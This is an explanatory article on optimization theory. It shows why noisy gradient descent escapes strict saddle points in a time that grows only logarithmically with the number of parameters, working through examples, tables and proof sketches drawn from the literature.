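# How long noisy gradient descent takes to escape strict saddle points, and why the time grows only logarithmically with dimension

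## What is a strict saddle point, and why was dimension expected to matter?

Gradient descent is a method for minimising a function of many variables. It repeatedly computes the direction in which the function rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way. Variants of it train most modern machine learning models, where the function is the loss, which measures how badly a model with given parameters fits its data.

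A saddle point is a point where gradient descent can stall. The slope there is zero in every direction, but the loss still falls along some line through the point, as the ground does on either side of a mountain pass. The saddle is strict if the surface curves downward at that point along such a line. With a little random noise, gradient descent can leave a strict saddle in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, or a fixed power of that logarithm. Earlier proofs allowed the time to grow much faster.

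### The update and the surface around a stationary point

Write f for the loss and x for the vector of parameters. The dimension d is the number of parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) collects the d partial derivatives of f, and one step of gradient descent is

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t),

where η is the step size. A point with ∇f(x) = 0 is a stationary point, and an iterate that lands on one stays there. Wadia, Dandi and Jordan (2024), in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning*, point out that on a nonconvex function this happens at maxima and saddles just as it does at minima.

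To tell these apart one needs second derivatives. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the d × d matrix of them. It is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Near a stationary point x* the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, and for a small displacement z

f(x* + z) ≈ f(x*) + ½ zᵀ∇²f(x*)z = f(x*) + ½(λ₁v₁² + … + λ_d v_d²),

where v_i is the component of z along the i-th eigenvector. In these coordinates the problem splits into d separate one-dimensional problems. The gradient along the i-th eigenvector is λ_i v_i, so one step replaces v_i by (1 − ηλ_i)v_i. With a positive eigenvalue and a small step size the component shrinks. With a negative eigenvalue it grows by a constant factor at every step, and the eigenvector is an unstable direction.

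Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, observed that gradient descent always moves in the right direction near such a saddle. The difficulty is the size of the step, which along each direction i is proportional to the curvature and to v_i, the iterate's current displacement from the saddle in that direction. An iterate with v_i exactly zero therefore makes no progress along direction i.

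### Four kinds of stationary point

*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) classifies stationary points by the signs of their Hessian eigenvalues. The point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. The standard example of a saddle is the origin of x² − y², where the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. From there, the function rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis.

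A saddle point is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no negative one. For example, x² + y³ has a degenerate saddle point at the origin, where the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The loss falls towards negative y, but only through the cubic term. Moving from the origin to y = −0.01 lowers it by 0.000001, while the same move lowers x² − y² by 0.0001. The Hessian alone is not enough to identify a degenerate saddle point, because x² + y⁴ has the same Hessian at the origin and a minimum there. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) notes that telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard for smooth functions in general. The theory avoids this problem by considering only strict saddle points.

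A strict saddle point is a stationary point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. The most negative eigenvalue is −γ, and γ is called the negative curvature. The definition does not constrain the other eigenvalues, so it also includes local maxima with negative curvature. This is deliberate, since anyone minimising a loss wants to leave both saddles and maxima. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) analyses losses whose stationary points are all either strict saddles or minima with only positive eigenvalues.

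### Smoothness constants and approximate stationarity

A statement about running time needs some limit on how quickly the surface can change, and the usual assumptions are two inequalities that hold for all x and y:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖

‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ ρ‖x − y‖

The norm of a matrix here is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The first constant, ℓ, bounds the absolute value of every Hessian eigenvalue. The second, ρ, bounds the error of the quadratic approximation at displacement z by ρ‖z‖³/6. For an exactly quadratic loss, ρ is zero.

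Since an algorithm seldom reaches a gradient of exactly zero, the theorems also need a tolerance. A point is ε-second-order stationary if

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and no eigenvalue of ∇²f(x) lies below −√(ρε).

Jin and colleagues explain the square root by units. ε has the units of a gradient, which are loss per distance. A Hessian is loss per distance squared, and ρ is loss per distance cubed. The product ρε therefore has the units of a squared Hessian, so its square root can serve as a threshold for curvature.

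The threshold √(ρε) also has a geometric reason. Suppose the Hessian at a stationary point has an eigenvalue −γ. Moving a distance r along its eigenvector produces a gradient of about γr, but the curvature may change by as much as ρr along the way. The negative curvature is therefore certain to persist only out to r = γ/ρ, where the gradient is of order γ²/ρ. Setting this gradient equal to the tolerance ε gives γ = √(ρε). Weaker curvature may vanish before the gradient is noticeably larger than ε.

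With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the curvature threshold is 0.01. If ε exceeds ℓ²/ρ, the threshold exceeds ℓ, so every point meets the curvature condition and the definition requires only a small gradient.

### A guarantee without dimension, and its gap

For the gradient condition alone there is a classical bound, and its proof takes a few lines. With step size η = 1/ℓ, the first smoothness inequality implies that each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2ℓ). As long as the gradient norm stays above ε, each step therefore removes more than ε²/(2ℓ). The loss starts at f(x₀) and cannot fall below its lowest value f*. Gradient descent must thus meet a point with gradient norm at most ε within

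2ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps.

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the bound in this form. Jin and colleagues omit the factor of 2, although their own descent lemma supplies it. The omission doesn't change how the bound scales. Wadia and colleagues state the result for convex functions, but the argument doesn't use convexity.

The dimension does not appear in this bound. A model with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as one with two, provided ℓ and the initial excess loss are the same. Carmon and colleagues proved that under the same assumption, a smoothness bound on the gradient alone, no algorithm improves on the 1/ε² rate in the worst case, even one that uses randomness and all higher derivatives. Their proof uses functions whose dimension grows as ε shrinks. *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions*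 (2022) shows that gradient descent is optimal in every dimension, including d = 1, among deterministic methods that use only first-order information.

Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so a small gradient is a good sign. On a nonconvex function, a run can satisfy the theorem's bound by ending at a saddle, where the gradient is also zero. Finding the global minimum is infeasible in general. Carmon and colleagues cite a result of Nemirovski and Yudin that the computation needed to get near it grows exponentially with d in the worst case. Second-order stationarity is a goal between these two. It excludes strict saddles, and it is enough for a fair number of practical problems.

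### An example in which every saddle is strict

Let M be a positive semidefinite matrix, that is, a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. Call its eigenvalues μ₁ > μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_d ≥ 0, with a gap between the first two, and its unit eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d. The task is to find the vector x for which the rank-one matrix xxᵀ comes closest to M, which amounts to finding the leading principal component. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, use the loss

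f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Its derivatives are

∇f(x) = ‖x‖²x − Mx

∇²f(x) = ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M.

(Jin and colleagues work the same example with ½ in front, but the gradient they print belongs to the version with ¼.)

The gradient vanishes when Mx = ‖x‖²x, so x is either zero or an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. The stationary points are the origin and the pairs ±√μ_k u_k. If an eigenvalue μ_k repeats, every vector of length √μ_k in its eigenspace is stationary, which does not affect the argument below.

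At ±√μ_k u_k the Hessian has the same eigenvectors as M, with curvature 2μ_k along u_k and μ_k − μ_i along any other u_i. For k = 1 all of these are positive, so ±√μ₁u₁ are minima, and both are global. For k > 1 with μ_k > 0, the curvature along u₁ is μ_k − μ₁, which is negative and at most −(μ₁ − μ₂). At the origin the Hessian is −M, whose most negative eigenvalue is −μ₁. So every stationary point other than the two minima has a direction of negative curvature, with magnitude γ at least the gap μ₁ − μ₂. If the gap is small, the saddle at √μ₂u₂ is nearly flat along u₁, the direction of escape.

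Chi and colleagues illustrate the loss with the 2 × 2 matrix that has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and the formulas above give the following values.

| Stationary point | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±(0.87, −0.87) | 0.0625 | 3 and 1 | global minimum |
| ±(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5625 | 1 and −1 | strict saddle |
| (0, 0) | 0.625 | −0.5 and −1.5 | local maximum |

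If gradient descent starts at (0.1, 0.1), its two coordinates stay equal in exact arithmetic, because the gradient's two components are equal whenever the coordinates are. With a small step size, the iterate moves along the diagonal and converges to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is nine times its minimum. This point meets the classical bound's criterion for success. But the curvature across the diagonal there is −1, so even a tiny displacement off the diagonal would begin to grow.

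Because this loss is a fourth-degree polynomial, no single ℓ or ρ holds over the whole space. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, therefore work in a bounded region ‖x‖² < Γ, for any Γ ≥ μ₁. Their constants, halved to match the factor ¼ here, are ℓ = 4Γ and ρ = 6√Γ. They also show that the iterates of gradient descent stay within a region of this kind, with or without perturbations.

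In this small example, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. Jin and colleagues list tensor decomposition, dictionary learning, phase retrieval and matrix completion among the problems that share these two features, under mild conditions and with suitable regularisation. For such problems, an algorithm that reliably escapes strict saddles finds a global minimum.

### One way down among millions

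The matrix example also shows why high dimension might make escape harder. If the eigenvalues of M are distinct, the saddle at √μ_k u_k has k − 1 unstable directions, and saddles with smaller k have lower loss. The saddle with the lowest loss, at √μ₂u₂, has only one unstable direction out of d.

Dauphin and colleagues argued that something similar holds much more widely. They drew on results from statistical physics about random Gaussian functions in high dimension. For these functions, saddles outnumber local minima by a ratio that grows exponentially with d, and the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues at a stationary point falls as the loss falls. They then searched for stationary points of a small neural network trained on reduced versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and found the same trend. Results from a network that small are weak evidence about large ones. Still, after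 this work saddles looked like the main obstacle to training, rather than bad local minima, and saddles at low loss seemed likely to have few escape directions.

If a loss has d = 1,000,000 parameters and a saddle point with one unstable direction, the component of a random nudge along that direction is typically about 1/√d of the nudge's length, or a thousandth. The gradient near the saddle is tiny and gives little indication of the unstable direction. Computing the Hessian would reveal it, but that matrix has a trillion entries.

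The first bounds on the escape time still grew quickly with the dimension d. Ge and colleagues showed that noisy gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d, and Jin and colleagues put the power in that bound at four or more. For a model with a million parameters, d⁴ is 10²⁴. But these were only upper bounds, and they seemed too pessimistic, since simple gradient methods were already training models of that size.

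## Why does leaving a quadratic saddle take time proportional to log d?

On an exactly quadratic loss, high dimension adds few steps to the escape, even when only one direction among millions leads out of the saddle. The early bounds left this open, but a few lines of algebra show it. High dimension shrinks the first displacement along the unstable direction by a factor of about √d. Gradient descent multiplies that displacement by a constant greater than 1 at every step, so it makes up the factor of √d in a number of steps proportional to ln √d, which is ½ ln d.

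The escape time in this section is the number of steps until the component along the unstable direction reaches a fixed length S. At that length, the component by itself lowers the loss by ½γS² from its value at the saddle.

### One random kick

Take a saddle with a single unstable direction, of curvature −γ, and let v_t be the iterate's component along it after t steps. Each step multiplies this component by 1 + ηγ, so

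v_t = (1 + ηγ)ᵗ v₀.

The other d − 1 components do not affect v_t. Suppose the iterate is exactly at the saddle, and the algorithm adds one kick of length r₀ in a uniformly random direction, then runs plain gradient descent.

To generate such a kick, draw d independent standard Gaussian numbers g₁, …, g_d and rescale the resulting vector to length r₀. Its component along the unstable direction is r₀g₁/√(g₁² + … + g_d²). The root in the denominator is close to √d: at d = 100 it is typically 10 give or take 0.7, and at a million it is 1,000 give or take 0.7. Writing g for g₁, the starting component therefore has size

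|v₀| ≈ r₀|g|/√d.

Setting (1 + ηγ)ᵗ r₀|g|/√d equal to S and taking logarithms gives the escape time:

t = [ln(S/r₀) + ½ ln d − ln|g|] / ln(1 + ηγ) ≈ (1/ηγ)[ln(S/r₀) + ½ ln d − ln|g|].

The last step uses ln(1 + ηγ) ≈ ηγ, which is accurate when ηγ is small. The prefactor 1/(ηγ) is the growth time, the number of steps in which the component grows by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. The bracket is the number of growth times needed to escape. The term ln(S/r₀) comes from the ratio between the escape distance and the length of the kick, and ½ ln d is added because only about 1/√d of the kick's length lies along the escape direction. The term −ln|g| varies with the random draw of g.

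With ηγ = 0.01, S/r₀ = 1000 and |g| = 1, the exact logarithm gives these times:

| Dimension d | Starting component | ½ ln d | Steps to reach S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | r₀/10 | 2.3 | 926 |
| 1,000,000 | r₀/1,000 | 6.9 | 1,388 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | r₀/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2,083 |

Going from a hundred parameters to a million lengthens the escape by half. Going on to a trillion lengthens it by half again.

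Curvature affects the escape time much more than dimension does. Doubling d adds about 35 steps, whereas halving γ doubles the time, from 1,388 steps to about 2,770 at d = one million. d would have to rise to nearly 10¹⁸ to cause the same delay. In the matrix example above, γ at the lowest saddle is the gap μ₁ − μ₂, so a small gap slows the escape far more than a large matrix does.

Near a quadratic saddle with Hessian H, each step multiplies the displacement by the fixed matrix I − ηH. Repeating this multiplication is the power method, a standard way to compute a leading eigenvector. Jin and colleagues point out that the best known running times for computing a leading eigenvector also include a factor of log d.

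### Unlucky kicks

A kick can be almost perpendicular to the escape direction, which makes |g| tiny and the term −ln|g| large. No fixed number of steps is enough for every draw, so a guarantee has to allow some failure probability δ.

The density of |g| is at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.8, so the chance that |g| falls below a small number s is at most 0.8s. So with probability at least 1 − δ, |g| is at least 1.25δ, and −ln|g| is less than ln(1/δ). The escape then takes at most ln(1/δ) extra growth times.

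In the example with a million parameters, |g| = 1 was slightly lucky, since only 32% of kicks give a |g| at least that large. Half of all kicks reach S within 1,428 steps, and 99.9% within about 2,060. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of a thousand takes about 694 more steps.

One can also look at this from the side of the starting points. Those that fail to reach S within T steps are the ones whose unstable component is smaller than S(1 + ηγ)⁻ᵀ. They form the stuck region, which on a quadratic loss is a flat slab around the saddle. Jin and colleagues describe its intersection with the ball of possible kicks as a straight band in two dimensions and a flat disk in many. (On other losses the disk bends.) Its share of all kicks is about

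0.8 · (S√d/r₀) · (1 + ηγ)⁻ᵀ,

as long as this number is small. Dimension enters as √d, because in high dimension most of a ball's volume lies close to any slice through its centre. But the slab gets thinner by a factor of e with every growth time. Multiplying d by 100 makes a failure ten times as likely, and 231 extra steps undo the damage.

### Noise at every step

Many algorithms add noise at every step. The 2019 version of perturbed gradient descent by Jin and colleagues, for example, replaces the gradient ∇f(x_t) with ∇f(x_t) + ξ_t. The noise ξ_t is Gaussian with variance r²/d in each coordinate, so its mean squared length is r².

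Starting from the saddle itself, the unstable component now obeys v_{t+1} = (1 + ηγ)v_t − ηξ, where ξ is the noise along that direction. Each past contribution has grown since it arrived, and the sum is

v_t = −η[(1 + ηγ)ᵗ⁻¹ξ₀ + (1 + ηγ)ᵗ⁻²ξ₁ + … + ξ_{t−1}].

This is a sum of independent Gaussians, so their variances add. The squared growth factors form a geometric series, and

Var(v_t) = η²(r²/d) · [(1 + ηγ)²ᵗ − 1] / (2ηγ + η²γ²).

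After a growth time or so the −1 is negligible, and for small ηγ so is the term η²γ². The standard deviation is then approximately

(r/√d) √(η/2γ) (1 + ηγ)ᵗ.

Jin and colleagues use the same expression in their proof and show that it is accurate to within a factor of √3 once t exceeds ln 2/(ηγ). They apply it to the difference between two runs with opposite noise along the unstable direction. This difference has twice the standard deviation of a single run.

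Apart from the constants, nothing has changed. Continual noise has the effect of a single kick of length r√(η/2γ), and the escape time is

t ≈ (1/ηγ)[ln(S/(r√(η/2γ))) + ½ ln d − ln|g|].

For ηγ = 0.01, adding noise at every step is equivalent to a single kick about seven times as long as ηr, the displacement that one step's noise causes. If S is 1,000 times ηr and d is a million, reaching S takes 1,388 steps after a single kick of length ηr and about 1,192 steps with noise at every step.

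The gain is modest because late noise has little time to grow. A disturbance at step τ ends up smaller than an equal one at the start by a factor of (1 + ηγ)^τ. In the example, noise from the first 100 steps accounts for 86% of the final variance. *Atypical exit events near a repelling equilibrium* (2019) similarly describes how, in continuous time, a very short initial period largely determines the direction of exit, and exponential growth then amplifies it.

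A run may also combine an initial kick with continual noise. *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem* (Almada, 2014) solves this case for a linear saddle in two dimensions. If the kick is much larger than the noise, it determines the side on which the iterate leaves and, to leading order, the exit time. If the two are comparable, their effects add, and the iterate is more likely to leave on the side of the kick. In d dimensions, both have the same factor 1/√d along the unstable direction, so their ratio does not depend on d.

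### Total noise and noise per coordinate

So far the total length of the noise has stayed fixed as d grows. One could instead fix its standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The unstable component of the kick is then σ|g| whatever the dimension, and the escape time becomes

t ≈ (1/ηγ)[ln(S/σ) − ln|g|].

The term ½ ln d disappears only because the total length of the kick is now about σ√d. If σ equals the r₀ of the table above, a thousandth of S, then at a million parameters the kick is as long as S, the distance the kick was meant to help the iterate cover. At a trillion parameters, it is a thousand times longer than S.

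On an exact quadratic with bounded curvature, keeping σ fixed as d grows temporarily raises the loss. A kick changes the loss by ½σ²(λ₁ + … + λ_d) on average, and this sum generally grows in proportion to d. On any other loss, a long kick also moves the iterate out of the region where the Hessian at the saddle describes the curvature well, which is guaranteed only within a distance of order γ/ρ. Analyses of escape therefore usually limit the total noise, and this limit adds the ½ ln d term to the escape time.

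The difference also explains an apparent conflict with Langevin Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm with the same update rule. It is designed to visit each point x with probability proportional to e^(−f(x)/T), where T is the temperature, and its noise per coordinate depends only on T and η. Matching the two updates gives T = ηr²/(2d), so perturbed gradient descent with fixed total noise is Langevin sampling at a temperature proportional to 1/d, as Jin and colleagues observe. At such a low temperature, the sampler can need a number of steps exponential in d to reach its target distribution. Leaving a strict saddle is much easier. The equivalent kick along the unstable direction has variance T/γ, and dimension affects the escape time only through T.

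### More than one unstable direction

If k directions share the same negative curvature, a kick has k chances to find one. Its components along them have a combined length of about r₀√(k/d), and the dimension term falls from ½ ln d to

½ ln(d/k).

The dimension term, ½ ln(d/k), depends on the ratio of parameters d to equally unstable directions k. Escape therefore takes about 926 steps with a million parameters and 10,000 unstable directions, the same as with 100 parameters and one unstable direction. The term is zero at a local maximum with equal curvature in every direction, where k = d, and it stays constant as d grows if a fixed share of the directions is unstable. The full ½ ln d applies to saddles with few unstable directions, which according to Dauphin and colleagues are mainly those at low loss.

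Extra directions also make a slow escape less likely, because all k components would have to be small at once. The additional time needed to limit the failure probability to δ falls to roughly (1/k) ln(1/δ) growth times.

When the curvatures differ, the component along the steepest direction outgrows the others by a factor that increases with time. If two directions start with equal components and one has 80% of the other's negative curvature, the steeper one's component is 16 times as large after 13.8 growth times, the length of the escape in the million-parameter example. But a large group of weaker directions can still reach S first, because its combined starting component is larger. A group of k_j directions with curvature −γ_j reaches S after about (1/ηγ_j)[ln(S/r₀) + ½ ln(d/k_j)] steps, and the fastest group sets the escape time.

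Suppose one direction has curvature −γ and all the others have −γ/2. The single direction needs ln(S/r₀) + ½ ln d growth times to escape. The others together need 2 ln(S/r₀), because they grow at half the rate but start with nearly the whole kick. The single direction is therefore faster only if √d is less than S/r₀, which in the running example holds up to a million parameters. At a trillion parameters, the weaker directions escape first, after about 1,385 steps compared with 2,083 for the single direction, and adding more parameters would not increase the escape time.

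In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse a small neural network with almost this structure. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A fixed "teacher" network adds the outputs of two such neurons, and a "student" network of the same form learns to imitate it. Training starts from small random weights and follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. No noise is added, so the random start serves as the kick.

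Both student neurons first move to the same point, halfway between the directions of the two teacher neurons. This point is a strict saddle, and the neurons must separate to leave it. Almost half the directions there are unstable. In one of these, the neurons separate towards their respective teachers, and the negative curvature is exactly twice that of the other unstable directions.

Let a be the initial separation of the neurons along this direction and r their average initial length. Li and colleagues proved that the time until the neurons are a set distance from the halfway line is

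(1/γ) ln(1/a) − ln(1/r),

up to an error that does not depend on d. The theorem holds for every d, under several conditions on the start. One condition is that r√d be small, which is the comparison between √d and S/r₀ from the example above. (The input dimension is half the number of parameters here, which shifts the logarithms only by a constant.)

At fixed r, the separation a is typically of order r/√d, and the formula contains (1/2γ) ln d, as the quadratic calculation predicts. At a fixed standard deviation σ per weight, a no longer depends on d, but a term ½ ln d remains because r is then of order σ√d. The formula implies that the approach to the saddle enlarges the separation by a factor of about r^(−γ), so a larger r means less enlargement. Fixed noise per coordinate therefore removes the logarithm from the time spent at a quadratic saddle, but the approach to the saddle can reintroduce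 it.

The team also ran simulations with σ = 0.0001 and five random starts per setting. The escape time grew roughly linearly with ln d at every angle they tried between the teacher neurons. The time from escape to the global minimum hardly changed with d.

### The older result from probability theory

Probabilists knew the logarithm long before anyone applied it to machine learning. They study a particle that follows a smooth flow while white noise of small strength ν pushes it about. If the flow is gradient flow on f, its equation is

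dX = −∇f(X) dt + ν dW,

where W is Brownian motion in d dimensions. Time is continuous here, and one unit of it corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent.

Kifer proved in 1981 that a particle starting at an unstable equilibrium leaves a fixed neighbourhood after a time close to

(1/γ) ln(1/ν).

The ratio of the exit time to this expression tends to 1 in probability as ν tends to zero. For a general flow, the largest growth rate of the linearised motion replaces γ.

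*Noisy Heteroclinic Networks* (Bakhtin, 2007) derives the exit time for a linear saddle in three lines. The unstable component equals νe^(γt) times an integral of discounted noise, which quickly converges to a Gaussian random variable N₁. The particle leaves the strip of half-width 1 when νe^(γt)|N₁| = 1, so the exit time is t = (1/γ) ln(1/(ν|N₁|)). The integral corresponds to the sum over past noise in the discrete calculation.

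Kifer's theorem gives the leading term and is silent about the random remainder. Day found the limiting distribution of that remainder in 1995. Bakhtin (2008), in *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium*, describes it explicitly for noise of equal strength in all directions, assuming that one direction is more unstable than all others. For a particle that starts at the saddle,

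τ − (1/γ) ln(1/ν) → h − (1/γ) ln(|N|/√(2γ)),

where τ is the exit time and N is a standard Gaussian. The number h takes one of two values, depending on the side of exit, and accounts for the journey from the saddle to the boundary. On a quadratic loss with the boundary at distance S, it is (1/γ) ln S. The remainder does not grow as the noise vanishes, so all the dependence on ν is in Kifer's term. Bakhtin also notes that, however many unstable directions there are, the motion is practically one-dimensional in this limit, since the most unstable direction wins.

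To compare this with perturbed gradient descent, we match the variance that builds up per unit of time, which gives ν = r√(η/d). Then ln(1/ν) contains the term ½ ln d, and dividing the exit time by η gives exactly the formula for noise at every step.

This substitution is only heuristic in high dimension, though, because the theorems keep d fixed while ν tends to zero. If ν shrinks because d grows, the space changes too, and the theorems don't rule out error terms that grow with d. The quadratic calculation holds at every d because its directions don't interact. Other losses need bounds whose constants don't depend on d, such as the one Li and colleagues obtained for their two neurons.

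With one unstable direction, the chance that the exit takes longer than m times the leading term T₁ = (1/γ) ln(1/ν) is proportional to ν^(m−1). This is the earlier result, in different notation, that reducing the failure probability to δ takes ln(1/δ) more growth times. Bakhtin and Chen (2019), in *Long exit times near a repelling equilibrium*, study equilibria at which every direction is unstable, with distinct growth rates γ₁ > γ₂ > … > γ_d. The chance of a late exit is again a power of ν, with an exponent equal to the sum of mγ_j/γ₁ − 1 over all directions where that number is positive.

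For example, suppose the second of two directions grows 80% as fast as the first, with m = 1.5 and ν = 0.0001. The first direction contributes 0.5 to the exponent and the second contributes 0.2. Up to constants, the second direction lowers the chance of a late exit from 1% to about 0.16%. If m is below 1.25, the second direction contributes nothing because it would not normally have carried the particle out by then.

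Leaving a minimum takes much longer because the particle has to climb against the flow. Bakhtin and Chen recall the classical result that this time is of order e^(c/ν²) for some constant c. With ν = 0.1 and c = γ = 1, Kifer's term is 2.3, while e^(c/ν²) is about 10⁴³. Weak noise can therefore move an iterate away from a strict saddle without pushing it out of a good minimum.

### Why the saddle must be strict

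The logarithm depends on exponential growth, and exponential growth depends on negative curvature. At a degenerate saddle the downhill force is proportional to a higher power of the displacement. To see what that does, compare gradient flow on the losses −x²/2, −x³/3 and −x⁴/4. Their equations of motion are x′ = x, x′ = x² and x′ = x³. Start each at x = 1/√d, the typical component of a kick of length 1, and let it run to x = 1. Integrating dx/x, dx/x² and dx/x³ between these limits gives the times

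½ ln d, √d − 1 and (d − 1)/2.

| Equation | d = 100 | d = 1,000,000 | d = 1,000,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = x | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| x′ = x² | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |
| x′ = x³ | 49.5 | about 500,000 | about 500 billion |

Under x′ = x, doubling the displacement takes time ln 2, however small the displacement is. Under x′ = x², doubling from x takes 1/(2x). When d is one million, the starting displacement 1/√d is 1/1000, so the first doubling takes 500 units of time, half of the total. Under x′ = x³, it takes 375,000, three quarters of the total. Starting at 1/√d adds little time at a strict saddle because the relative growth rate does not depend on the displacement. It adds much more at a degenerate saddle, where the relative growth rate falls as the displacement shrinks.

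The cubic case is also harder because half of all kicks never lead to escape. These kicks move the iterate to negative x, the uphill side, where x′ = x² brings it back towards the saddle but never past it.

Continual noise helps with both problems. Giacomin and Merle (2015), in *Weak noise and non-hyperbolic unstable fixed points*, study motion in one dimension under a loss that falls like a power xᵐ near the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the noise moves the particle faster than the slope does. Noise of strength ν takes a time of order x²/ν² to spread the particle over a distance x, while the slope takes about x^(2−m). These times are equal at x = ν^(2/m), so the escape time is of order ν^(−2(m−2)/m). This is ν^(−2/3) for the cubic and ν^(−1) for the quartic, compared with ln(1/ν) for a quadratic maximum.

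Putting ν = 1/√d into these expressions, with the same reservation as before, gives d^(1/3) and d^(1/2). At a million parameters, these times are about 100 and 1,000 units, far less than after a single kick in the quartic case, but they still grow as powers of d rather than as log d. The distinction matters in practice because *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies networks that have a degenerate saddle where all weights are zero.

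## Why does the quadratic calculation still work on a real loss?

On a quadratic loss, the component along the unstable direction grows by the same factor at every step, regardless of the other components. On any other loss, the Hessian changes as the iterate moves, and the other d − 1 components can push the iterate either way along the unstable direction. In 2019 Jin and colleagues proved that the escape time still grows only logarithmically with d despite this interference. Their proof compares two copies of a run that start slightly apart. Most of the interference affects both copies equally, so it cancels in the difference between them.

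The shortest version of the proof deals with a single random kick followed by plain gradient descent. (Noise at every step requires more probability theory, which is in the paper's appendix.) The kick starts from a base point x̃, which need not be an exact saddle. At x̃, the gradient norm is at most ε and the most negative Hessian eigenvalue is −γ, with γ at least √(ρε). In this section, the escape time is the number of steps until the loss has fallen by a set amount F from its value just after the kick. The stuck region is the set of kicks for which the escape time is more than T steps.

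### How the other directions interfere

A small example shows what could go wrong. Let x be the coordinate along the single unstable direction and y the vector of the other d − 1 coordinates, and take the loss

f(x, y) = −½x² + ½‖y‖² + ½a·x‖y‖².

The first two terms are a quadratic saddle, and the third makes the curvature change from place to place. Under gradient flow the unstable coordinate obeys

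x′ = x − ½a‖y‖².

After a kick of length R, x has size about R/√d, while ‖y‖ is close to R. With a = 1, R = 0.01 and a million parameters, x starts at about 0.00001 and the interfering term at 0.00005. The interference is five times as strong as the growth, so at first it determines which way x moves.

It fades as y shrinks. To leading order ‖y‖ decays like e^(−t), and the equation for x then has the solution

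x(t) = (x₀ − a‖y₀‖²/6)eᵗ + (a‖y₀‖²/6)e^(−2t).

So x eventually grows exponentially, but as if it had started from x₀ − a‖y₀‖²/6 instead of x₀. A run gets stuck if x₀ is close to a‖y₀‖²/6, so the stuck region is a thin curved sheet instead of a flat slab.

The sheet bends by much more than its thickness. Suppose a run escapes once |x| reaches 0.1 and has 20 growth times to do so. The sheet is then 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ thick, and about four kicks in a million land in it. But between the centre of the ball of kicks and its edge, the sheet bends by aR²/6, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. A flat slab thick enough to contain the whole sheet would also contain 45% of all kicks, and extra steps would not help, because they make the sheet thinner but not flatter. In their first paper on the subject, Jin and colleagues remarked that approximating the stuck region by a flat disk loses polynomial factors in the dimension.

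The sheet has a formula in this example but not for a general loss, so the proof bounds the thickness of the stuck region without determining its shape.

### A run that makes little progress stays close to its start

The quadratic approximation is only good near x̃, so the proof first needs a reason why a stuck run cannot wander off. The reason is that gradient descent pays for movement with a fall in the loss. If η is at most 1/ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least ½η‖∇f‖², by the same inequality that gave the classical bound. The length of the step is η‖∇f‖, so

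‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖² = η²‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ 2η[f(x_k) − f(x_{k+1})].

Add this up over t steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a path's total length is at most t times the sum of its squared steps. Hence at every step τ up to t,

‖x_τ − x₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt[f(x₀) − f(x_t)]).

The run must either improve the loss or stay near its starting point. *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2017) introduced this argument as "improve or localize". Its method uses momentum, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. The paper therefore replaces the loss with f(x) + ‖v‖²/(2η), where v is the latest movement of the iterate. This quantity is analogous to the total energy of a ball rolling on the surface.

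The inequality involves neither the Hessian nor the dimension. If the loss falls by less than F in T steps, the run stays within √(2ηTF) of its starting point. Jin and colleagues chose F, T and the other quantities in the proof to make this distance small enough for the next part of the proof. All of these quantities except the step size depend on a number ι, which sets how many growth times the run may take. The last column gives their values for ℓ = ρ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and ι = 45.6, the right ι for a million parameters.

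| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 1/ℓ | 1 |
| Steps allowed T | ιℓ/√(ρε) | 4,560 |
| Required fall in loss F | √(ε³/ρ)/(50ι³) | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Localization radius S | √(ε/ρ)/(4ι) | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Radius R of the ball of kicks | ε/(400ι³ℓ) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |

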